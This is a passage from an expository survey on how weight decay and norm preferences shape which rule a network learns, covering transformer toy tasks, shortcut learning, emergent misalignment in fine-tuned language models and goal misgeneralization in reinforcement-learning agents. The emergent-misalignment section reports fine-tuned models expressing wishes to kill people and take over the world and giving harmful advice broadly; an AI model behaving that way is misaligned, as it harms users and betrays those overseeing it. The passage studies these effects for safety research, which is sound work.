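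Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, observed a similar narrowing in transformers trained to label strings of up to 40 parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it contains as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Half the training strings satisfied both rules, like `(())`, and half satisfied neither, like `(()`. To find out which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings such as `)(`, which are true under the counting rule and false under the nesting rule.

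They trained 270 small transformers with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay λ of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. An attention head is a unit that determines which positions a layer draws on. They trained each configuration 15 times, using every combination of five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training strings.

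All 60 one-layer models trained with decay followed the counting rule on the ambiguous strings. Of the 30 trained without decay, 12 did. The output of the other 18 depended only on the first symbol and was "true" if that symbol was an opening parenthesis.

The first-symbol rule mislabels half of the false training strings, so it is not a third way to fit the data. The 18 models must have had some other mechanism that gave the right answers on familiar strings but not on the ambiguous ones. Most one-layer models seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage early in training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the mechanism from that stage remains unless weight decay removes it. If so, that mechanism would resemble the null-space part of a linear model's weights.

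Among the deeper models, the effect of decay depended on depth. Two-layer models tended to follow the nesting rule, and decay made them do so more consistently. Three-layer models varied widely, and decay moved them toward counting. The same penalty on the same data thus favored different rules in different architectures, as it did for linear and diagonal networks. Across the whole set of models, changing only the random initial weights or the order of the data sometimes changed the share of ambiguous strings that a model classified as false by more than 90 percentage points.

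The slow drift along the zero-loss set may not explain these results. Each model trained on a million strings, counting repeats, with a learning rate of 0.0001. If the optimizer applied decay as AdamW does, even one step per string would have shrunk a weight with no opposing gradient by only about 10% at λ = 0.001, and training in batches, which takes fewer steps, would have shrunk it much less. If the optimizer was Adam with the penalty in the loss, decay could have had a larger effect, because Adam enlarges small gradients. The difference between 60 of 60 and 12 of 30 is strong evidence that decay affected the rule, but the mechanism is unclear.

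Li and colleagues mainly aimed to predict a model's rule from its attention on familiar strings. They looked for heads that distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head. Yet when they flattened the attention in models with the most common type of these heads, the models followed the rule more closely, so the heads worked against the rule even though they were a sign of it. Weight decay made this type of head more common, so it doesn't simply reduce a network to the parts that its rule needs.

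### New combinations of familiar operations

In the parentheses task, neither rule is correct until someone specifies which one is intended. Several rules also fit the training data in compositional tasks, but there the intended rule is clearly the one that applies familiar operations in combinations absent from training.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, gave transformers a number followed by two letters, each standing for an operation. The letter a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8, so the input 23, a, b should give 29. They trained on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of letters and held out (c, d) and (d, c) for testing. A network can fit the training data by learning the four operations or a separate total for each of the 14 pairs. Both methods work for new numbers with familiar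 pairs, but only the first gives the correct result for c followed by d, which is to subtract 10.

Zhang and colleagues fixed weight decay at λ = 0.01 and varied the size of the initial weights. With the largest initial weights, the networks mostly memorized and did poorly on new inputs even for pairs seen in training. With smaller ones, they learned those pairs but failed on the two unseen pairs. With the smallest, they learned the separate operations and handled unseen pairs too. Some of the networks that had learned only the pairs gave the same answer for (c, d) and (d, c), so they had learned that order doesn't matter but not what each letter does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining small initial weights with strong decay, which they call complexity control, favors the rule that composes the separate operations.

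*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) reports that transformers with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better than those with large initial weights and weak decay on SCAN and COGS, which test compositional language understanding, and on PrOntoQA, which tests logical reasoning. But those comparisons changed the size of the initial weights and the decay together, so they don't show how much decay contributed.

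In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) varied weight decay (λ) and the size of the initial weights separately. Each of eight symbols stood for a random rearrangement of 16 items, and a two-layer transformer had to apply two rearrangements in turn. The transformer trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and was tested on the other 19. Without decay, accuracy on the unseen pairs was 13% to 17% at every size of initial weights. Accuracy was much higher with λ at 0.0003 or 0.001, and the best average over three runs was 90%. At λ = 0.003 and above, it fell back to the low level except when the initial weights were small.

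In Ali's results, smaller initial weights were not always better. In a further test with 12 runs per setting, every run with the larger initial weights reached at least 84%, while only 8 of the 12 with the smaller ones passed 50%.

The timing of decay also mattered. Runs of 20,000 steps with constant decay reached 91% accuracy on unseen pairs. When decay was four times as strong but applied for only 5,000 steps, accuracy was between 74% and 93% if those steps fell in the middle of training, but about 15% if they were the first or last 5,000. Starting the early period 100 steps later raised average accuracy from 15% to 61%.

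These effects are surprisingly large for the update rule that Ali gives. With a learning rate of 0.003 and λ = 0.001, decay would shrink an unopposed weight by only about 6% in 20,000 steps, which is far too little to explain the slow phase. If the program instead removed a fraction λ of each weight at every step, the same run would last 20 decay periods, which would fit the results better. The comparison between decay and no decay holds in either case, but the reported values of λ may not be a guide for other experiments.

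Norm plausibly explains the benefit. Eight rearrangements describe the training data more compactly than 45 separate ones, just as the rotation circuit for modular addition is more compact than a long list of sums. A shortcut such as grass can be as simple as the core feature or simpler, so it doesn't have this disadvantage. Decay also can't select a rule that training never reaches. On a SCAN task that requires using a newly learned word in commands, Ali's two-layer transformers didn't learn the compositional rule under any of the decay schedules tested.

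### Shortcuts with exceptions

In practice a shortcut usually fails on some training examples. If a few of the cows stand on sand, only shape, the core feature, predicts every training label correctly. A network can still rely on the grass if it memorizes the exceptions.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a linear classifier that can use either a core feature or a shortcut. The core feature equals the label, 1 or −1. The shortcut has size B and agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples. The other inputs are noise unrelated to the label, but the classifier can use them to recognize individual examples.

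The two strategies have different norms. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the shortcut fails on k of them. Suppose also that the classifier's lead, which is its score multiplied by the label, must be at least 1 on every example.

- **Core feature alone.** This takes a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1.
- **Shortcut plus memorized exceptions.** A weight of 1/B gives most examples a lead of 1 but gives the k exceptions a lead of −1. The weights on the noise must therefore add 2 to each exception. To do this, multiply each exception's noise by its label, add up the results, and scale the sum by 2/d. This works because the product of a noise vector with itself is about d, while its product with another is usually much smaller. The noise weights have a squared norm of about 4k/d.

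The total for the shortcut strategy is therefore about

1/B² + 4k/d

Puli and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form, with extra terms for random fluctuations. They also prove a lower bound for every classifier that relies at least as much on the core feature as on the shortcut, including those that also use noise. Without the fluctuation terms, its tightest version is roughly

1/(4 + d/n)

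With 10,000 examples of 5,000 inputs each, 10 exceptions and a shortcut of size 20, the shortcut strategy has a squared norm of about 0.01. Any classifier that relies mainly on the core feature has a squared norm of at least about 0.22. The minimum-norm classifier, which is also the one with the largest margin for its norm, therefore relies mainly on the shortcut.

Training can still favor shortcuts when there are more training examples than weights, as there are here. In regression, that much data would normally leave no freedom to choose among solutions, but a classifier only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary, and many boundaries can do so.

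In their main experiment, Puli and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each and a shortcut of size 10. They tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label in only 10% of examples. The classifier fitted every training example, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and on about 30% of the others.

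The theorem does not cover this run, because the constants in its proof require d to be more than five million times k, and here d is only about three times k. The formula for the shortcut strategy also gives a squared norm of 1.34, higher than the 1 for the core feature alone. A mixture of the core feature, the shortcut and noise can have a lower norm than either strategy, but at this size the evidence comes from the experiment, not the proof.

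Explicit weight decay did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 inputs, a coefficient of 10⁻⁸ raised test accuracy to about 50%, which is chance, and larger coefficients gave worse results than no decay. The gain is difficult to interpret, because so small a coefficient should hardly change the weights if the optimizer applied decay in the usual AdamW way. Puli and colleagues suggest that when the norm is tightly limited, the shortcut and noise together give a lower loss than the core feature, so a heavier penalty increases reliance on the shortcut.

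### Equal leads as a remedy

Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. A classifier that uses only the core feature has the same margin on every training example. Relying on the shortcut raises the margin on most examples and lowers it on those where the shortcut points to the wrong class. They prove that if there are more training examples than input dimensions, a linear classifier with the same positive margin on every training example uses only the core feature.

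To do this, they use losses that stop rewarding a lead once it reaches a certain size. One adds a multiple of the squared output score to cross-entropy, so it penalizes the network's outputs on the training data instead of its parameters. The table compares this loss with ordinary cross-entropy on two image datasets and one dataset of online comments. It reports accuracy for the worst group, where each group combines one label with one value of the shortcut.

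| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Cross-entropy | With squared-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 60.1% | 69.9% |

These are averages of only two runs, but three other losses of the same kind also did better than cross-entropy on all three datasets. Cross-entropy did worse than the new losses even though Puli and colleagues tuned weight decay for every method.

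Decay may still have helped within ordinary training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points across combinations of learning rate and decay, and a combination with high values of both did best. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values make training unstable, which keeps the margins from growing, as their own losses do. Because the learning rate changed too, the result doesn't isolate the effect of decay.

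Equalizing the leads works only if the training data contain exceptions to the shortcut. In the two-feature model, the shortcut and the rule both fit every training example. With B = 3, the weights (0.1, 0.3) already give each example a lead of exactly 1, yet they fail when the shortcut reverses.

### Colored borders on images

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, make the opposite assumption, that relying on a shortcut takes a larger norm than relying on core features, so that weight decay eventually moves a network away from the shortcut. From this assumption they derive the same kind of delay law that earlier work proposed for grokking. However, their explanation of why networks learn the shortcut first assumes that the shortcut has the smaller norm.

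To test it, they added colored borders to CIFAR-10 images. Each of the ten classes had its own color, which appeared on 95% of that class's training images. They then measured accuracy on images without borders.

| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 58–69% (λ = 0.001 to 0.01) | 55–58% (0.05 to 0.3) | 26–44% (0.5 to 1) |
| ResNet-18 without normalization | 60.0% (0.01) | 69.8% (0.1) | 49.5% (1) |
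| ResNet-18 with batch normalization | 73.9% (0.01) | 78.1% (0.1) | 74.7% (1) |

The two ResNets did best at intermediate decay, as predicted. The six-layer network did at least as well with weak decay, although Truong and Truong describe its accuracy as peaking at intermediate decay. Even for the ResNets, higher accuracy on clean images may not mean less reliance on the borders, because decay can also improve image recognition in general.

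A falling norm was not enough to produce the change either. With group normalization, the ResNet's squared norm fell by 67% from its peak, compared with 66% with batch normalization, but its accuracy on clean images was only 50.5%.

The shortcut's reliability affected accuracy much more than weight decay did. With λ = 0.1, the six-layer network's accuracy on clean images was 78.2% when the border matched the class on half of the training images, 74.8% when it matched on 80% of them, 58.5% when it matched on 95%, and 10.2% when it always matched. The shortcut fits the training data as well as the rule only in the last case, where the network did no better than guessing among ten classes.

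The image network failed more completely than the linear model would suggest. With weights of 0.1 and 0.3, the linear model still classifies an input correctly when the shortcut is absent, because the core feature contributes 0.1. The image network behaved more like the diagonal network, which gives all its weight to the larger feature. A preference for a small norm could explain this, but the network may instead have learned little about the objects because it soon fitted the data using the borders.

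Weight decay did not improve worst-group accuracy on ordinary photographs. On Waterbirds, it stayed between 7% and 9% at every strength of decay. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, it fell slightly, from 89.1% at λ = 0.001 to 87.0% at λ = 1. Truong and Truong attribute this to the shortcut and intended features not differing clearly in norm in these datasets. If such a difference can be absent or reversed, one has to measure it before predicting what decay will do.

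### When a reliable shortcut helps

A more reliable shortcut made results worse in the border experiment, but it can also help a network find the true rule. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained transformers on lists of five integers between 0 and 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. The test used 2,048 lists on which the shortcut was wrong. A run counted as a success if it got all of them right at any regular check during training. The table shows the successes out of 30 runs with λ = 0.1.

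| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang attribute the larger network's successes to shortcut saturation. When the shortcut is right on 90% of the examples, the network learns it quickly, and the loss and gradients on those examples nearly disappear. The remaining 10% then dominate training. At the end of training, their gradient was on average about 17 times as large as that of the other examples. A two-layer network apparently has the capacity to learn the true rule while it still uses the shortcut, whereas a one-layer network stays with the shortcut. The evidence is correlational, and the second layer did not help in all of their tasks.

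Stronger decay made the true rule less stable. At λ = 0.4, 21 of the 30 larger networks learned the rule at some point, but only 6 kept it, and the other 15 returned to near-shortcut performance. The runs lasted about 24 decay periods at this strength and about 6 at λ = 0.1, so decay had plenty of time to act in both cases. The networks may have relapsed because the true rule required a larger norm, and a strong enough penalty on that norm outweighed the loss from errors on some of the exceptions. But some networks also lost the rule at λ = 0.1, and Chou and Hoang did not measure the norm that each rule needs. They also did no runs without decay, so the experiment can't show whether the networks needed decay to find the true rule.

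## Norm and the spread of misaligned behavior in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a small dataset, can also leave several rules that fit the data. If every training example is a piece of bad medical advice, the model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything. In many experiments, models have moved toward the broader rule. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behavior after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

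Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked unrelated questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterward for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. In most of these experiments, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50.

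The effect varies between models and datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. With other datasets, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found misalignment even in a model with one billion parameters, in up to 9% of answers.

One proposed explanation is that the broad rule requires a smaller change to the model's weights than the narrow one. Whether weight decay would favor the broad rule depends on what it pulls the weights toward.

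### Decay toward zero and decay toward the pretrained model

Full fine-tuning changes all the weights W of a model, starting from their pretrained values W₀. Ordinary weight decay pulls W toward zero, so it also shrinks what the model learned in pretraining. Many experiments instead train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter leaves W₀ fixed and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

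W = W₀ + AB

Training software normally applies decay only to the weights being trained (*On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters*, 2025), so here it shrinks A and B but not W₀. If A and B both reach zero, the pretrained model remains. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Tian, Huang and Kira, 2024) uses this fact to limit how far a model moves from its starting point.

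In full fine-tuning, a different penalty has a similar effect:

(λ/2)‖W − W₀‖²

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls this penalty L2-SP and finds it much more effective than the ordinary L2 penalty for fine-tuning image networks.

The two-parameter model from the first section shows how the two kinds of decay select among zero-loss solutions. Suppose pretraining produced the weights (3, 1), and the only new example is 1 + 1 = 2.

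| Solution | Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Decay toward zero | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Decay toward the pretrained weights | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Both solutions fit the new example, but decay toward zero also changes the output for (1, −1), which the example does not constrain, while decay toward the pretrained weights preserves it. Gradient descent without decay would also end at (2, 0), because it never changes the difference between the two weights. Fine-tuning a linear model therefore finds the solution closest to the pretrained weights even without decay, so a preference for small changes is not by itself evidence that weight decay had an effect.

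Weight decay on a LoRA adapter also favors low-rank updates. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, explain that an L2 penalty on the adapter's matrices A and B amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as in the factorized models of earlier sections. For a language model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, they found that the best update had rank 749 without a penalty, 107 at penalty strength λ = 0.001, and 3 at λ = 0.01.

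In the rest of this section, "norm" means the size of the learned change, not the norm of the whole network.

### Forcing a narrow solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, asked why models fine-tuned on a narrow task don't learn only that task. They had GPT-4o write harmless medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 6,000 of the wrong answers.

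The first attempt to keep the misalignment narrow was to mix good advice from other fields into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. When the share was one thirteenth, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model had also hardly learned to give bad medical advice.

They succeeded by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They wrote questions and answers in fields other than medicine, such as finance, and penalized any difference between the fine-tuned model's predictions on this text and the original model's. They did not penalize changes to its medical answers. The table gives the rates from the first version of the work, in 2025.

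| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted twelve to one with good advice | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

With a weak KL penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until Soligo and colleagues scaled up the learned weights, which produced broad misalignment. These models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers. With a stronger penalty, scaling up the weights no longer had this effect, and the comparisons below use only models for which this was true.

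The model's misalignment also stayed narrow when it was trained repeatedly on very few examples, about four for the smallest adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one, although it then gave bad medical advice much less often. This resembles the critical dataset size in grokking, below which storing the examples takes less norm than learning a rule. Soligo and colleagues did not test whether the same mechanism explains their result.

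Other papers also found that a KL penalty limits the spread of misaligned behavior, but their results differ on whether mixing other examples into the training data helps. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven methods and found that a simple KL penalty on examples of good behavior worked better than more sophisticated methods, while adding such examples to the training data was not enough. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), got better results from mixing by choosing examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the original model does. The table shows single runs of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another set of bad medical advice.

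| Training | Misaligned answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 51.7% | 19.8% |
| KL penalty on the training data | 35.8% | 1.6% |
| Penalty on changes in internal activations | 51.3% | 20.2% |
| 5% selected good examples | 52.4% | 1.5% |

Here the KL penalty also reduced what the model learned about the medical task, probably because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the medical examples themselves. Different ways of pulling a model toward the original are not equivalent. In the third row, an L2 penalty on changes in the activations (the numbers passed between layers) had almost no effect at the strength they chose. A penalty on changes in the weights could act differently from both.

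### Loss, norm and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions for three kinds of learned change to the model's middle layer. Two were LoRA adapters, of rank 1 and rank 32. The third was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations regardless of the prompt.

They first measured efficiency, meaning how low a training loss a solution reaches for a given norm. They multiplied each finished solution's learned weights by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the broad solution's lowest loss. This held for all three kinds of change.

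This resembles the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking, except that both circuits in grokking could fit the training data, while the narrow solution here fit the data less well than the general one at every scale.

The second test added noise. If x is the learned change and y is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

With ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 0.8 of the original and adds 0.6 of the noise. If y is as long as x, the total norm stays the same, so the test measures sensitivity to direction alone. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the broad solution's. A solution that tolerates such noise occupies a wider region of low loss, which training may reach more easily.

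Finally, Soligo and colleagues started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the broad solution, so the narrow solution was not stable under training on the medical data alone.

They also found that, for a given norm, the broad change altered the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more. They suggest that pretraining had already given the model a strong general concept of misaligned behavior, which a small change can activate, but they did not test this with pretraining experiments. The 2026 version of *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* again reports that the broad solution has lower loss, is more robust to noise and has more influence on predictions for pretraining text.

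### What a conditional rule costs

The narrow rule is to give bad advice only if the question is medical. This condition, which the broad rule lacks, could increase the norm, the training loss or both.

A toy adapter with two weights illustrates the role of norm. One weight, b, makes bad advice more likely on every prompt. The other, m, acts only on medical prompts, through an existing signal of size s that marks a prompt as medical. If fitting the training data requires a total change of 1, every solution satisfies b + s·m = 1. This is equivalent to the two-feature model of the previous section, so the smallest-norm solution again splits the change between the two weights.

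| Size of medical signal s | Squared norm, always (b only) | Squared norm, only if medical (m only) | Smallest squared norm | Change on other prompts at smallest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A conditional rule does not always need a larger norm than a general one. If the model already has a strong signal for medical questions, the condition adds little norm, and the smallest-norm solution hardly affects other prompts. Language models recognize medical questions easily, yet the measurements suggest that the narrow rule needed the larger norm, at least for a change confined to one layer. A likely reason is that the general concept of misaligned behavior is even easier to activate, which corresponds to a small s in the toy model.

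A conditional model, which gives bad advice only on medical questions, incurs extra loss when it is unsure whether a question is medical. A question about a sore jaw, for example, could be medical or dental, so the model has to split its probability between good and bad advice. An unconditional model, which always gives bad advice, doesn't need to classify the question. Even rare mistakes can raise the average cross-entropy loss a lot if the model is confident in them. Suppose the unconditional model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on every training question, for an average loss of 0.11. Suppose the conditional model gives it 0.95 on 98% of the questions but only 0.001 on the remaining 2%, which it fails to recognize as medical. Its average loss is 0.19, although it does better on nearly every question.

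This explanation is still a hypothesis. If it is right, the narrow model's extra loss should come mainly from the training questions that look least medical. Checking this would test the explanation directly, without measuring the norm.

### Why this was not a tie

The broad solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one, so gradient descent could have favored it even without weight decay or a bias toward small changes. The return to the broad solution doesn't separate the effect of loss from the effect of norm either, because moving toward that solution lowered the loss.

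The higher loss of the narrow solution may also come partly from the training method. Adding a KL penalty usually makes a model fit the medical data somewhat less well, so this training may have missed better narrow solutions. *BLOCK-EM* offers some support for this possibility. It identifies a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behavior and discourages the model from strengthening them during fine-tuning. Across six domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the training task.

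However, another attempt to block the broad solution also destroyed the narrow skill. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a set of directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model then gave no misaligned answers, but its score on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients instead had almost no effect on broad misalignment, which was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in an ordinary run. How well the two behaviors can be separated seems to depend on which features one blocks and how.

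Soligo and colleagues measured the norm of finished solutions but did not vary the strength of weight decay. Their results therefore show what a norm penalty would favor, but not whether one influenced training. They acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they did not test whether the measures predict how new models would generalize.

### Misalignment falls with distance from the training data

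The broad solution, "bad advice about everything", also tends to produce less harmful answers to prompts that are less like the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models in 12 combinations of model and dataset, then scored the harmfulness of their answers to 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They also measured how far each prompt's internal representation in the original model was from the average representation of the training prompts. This distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before.

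The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. Even so, the pattern appeared in all 12 combinations and across many layers. It did not appear consistently in models that had only been instructed to be evil.

This result counts against a rule that ignores the prompt, but it is compatible with a preference for small changes. Gradient descent moves a linear model's weights only along combinations of the training inputs, so the output changes most on inputs similar to the training data and not at all on inputs orthogonal to it. A smallest-change solution should therefore spread to prompts similar to the training data and weaken as prompts become less similar. Li and colleagues did not measure norms, so their data can't show whether this explains the result.

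Other results from Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a single broad solution that every harmful dataset activates. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different datasets learned nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In one model that Li and colleagues tested, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

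The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. An account based on norm would have to explain why the same harmful content favors the broad solution much more in one format than in another.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar sensitivity to the length of answers. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The apparent ease of moving a model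 between two behaviors can therefore depend on a property of the data unrelated to harm. This doesn't refute the stability test of Soligo and colleagues, who compared both solutions on the same medical data.

### Does the low rank of the adapter cause the spread?

A low-rank adapter can make only a limited set of changes. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that such an adapter lacks the capacity to learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so training amplifies a general trait that the model already has. If so, misalignment should be rare at very low ranks, where the model learns little. It should peak at intermediate ranks and fall at high ranks, where the adapter can learn the specific skill.

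Cundy, at the safety research organization FAR.AI, tested this by training adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on insecure code, with three runs per rank. The loss on held-out code fell steadily as the rank rose, while misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. This matches the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, two of the evaluation questions produced most of the effect, and the runs above rank 192 used lower-precision weights. Misalignment also remained statistically significant at high ranks.

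All 12 of Li and colleagues' models became misaligned through full fine-tuning, so the effect does not require a low-rank adapter, though an adapter may still strengthen it.

### Training schedules and the strength of decay

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for less harmful solutions by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using LoRA adapters and 29 different schedules. When one run had both a lower training loss and better-aligned answers than another, its alignment score was at most 1.5 points out of 100 higher on their 320 questions about harmful topics. Runs with lower training loss generally gave less aligned answers, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score.

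The schedules may all have led to the same kind of solution, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so this doesn't rule out a narrow one. But the result complicates any test of weight decay. Strong decay on an adapter limits how much the model learns from the harmful data, so it could reduce misalignment by raising the training loss, without favoring one rule over another. A fair test would have to compare runs with equal training loss.

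Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and looked for the last one that was no less aligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. This delay in misalignment resembles grokking. It doesn't fit easily with the idea that the broad solution is the easier one to find, although a test based on 720 answers per model could have missed small early changes.

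Weight decay is an unlikely cause of this delay, because the runs lasted only 43 steps. Fine-tuning is usually too short for decay to matter much, as calculated in an earlier section, and the same is true of adapters. With the learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.01 used by Kaczér and colleagues, even 5,400 steps would shrink A and B by only about 0.5%. Their product, which is the update to the weights, would shrink by about 1% because both matrices decay (*Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters*, 2026).

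None of these experiments varied weight decay by itself, and there may be no published study of emergent misalignment that does. Such a study would need far stronger decay than is usual in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, λ would have to be 10 for the run to last even one decay period. The study would also have to test adapters and full fine-tuning separately, because strong decay would pull an adapted model back toward its original behavior but a fully fine-tuned model away from it.

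## Whether a small norm favors particular kinds of goals

A goal here means what a system's choices reliably bring about across situations, including ones absent from training. Two goals are tied if pursuing either leads to equally good behavior throughout training. The training loss is then the same for both, so weight decay may determine which one the system learns, as it did with addition and doubling.

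### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced such a tie in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. The agent started each level on the left and earned a reward only by reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels the coin lay at the right end, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and went on to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

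The share of coins collected is weak evidence of the agent's goal, because an agent that runs right hits many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, and a program that only chose among rightward moves got it in 55.5%.

A single training run can also produce two different goals. The agent had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward, both built on the same image-processing network. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, the actor moved it through and away from those positions in all 114 cases. We therefore can't identify the goal by examining one part of the network and have to infer it from behavior.

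In another test, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the task and concluded that the agents detected the object through one particular color channel. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and changing only the random seed could change an agent's preferences.

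A few examples can be enough to decide between goals that fit the rest of the training data equally well. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, they had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped using location as a guide.

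### When decay could change the outcome

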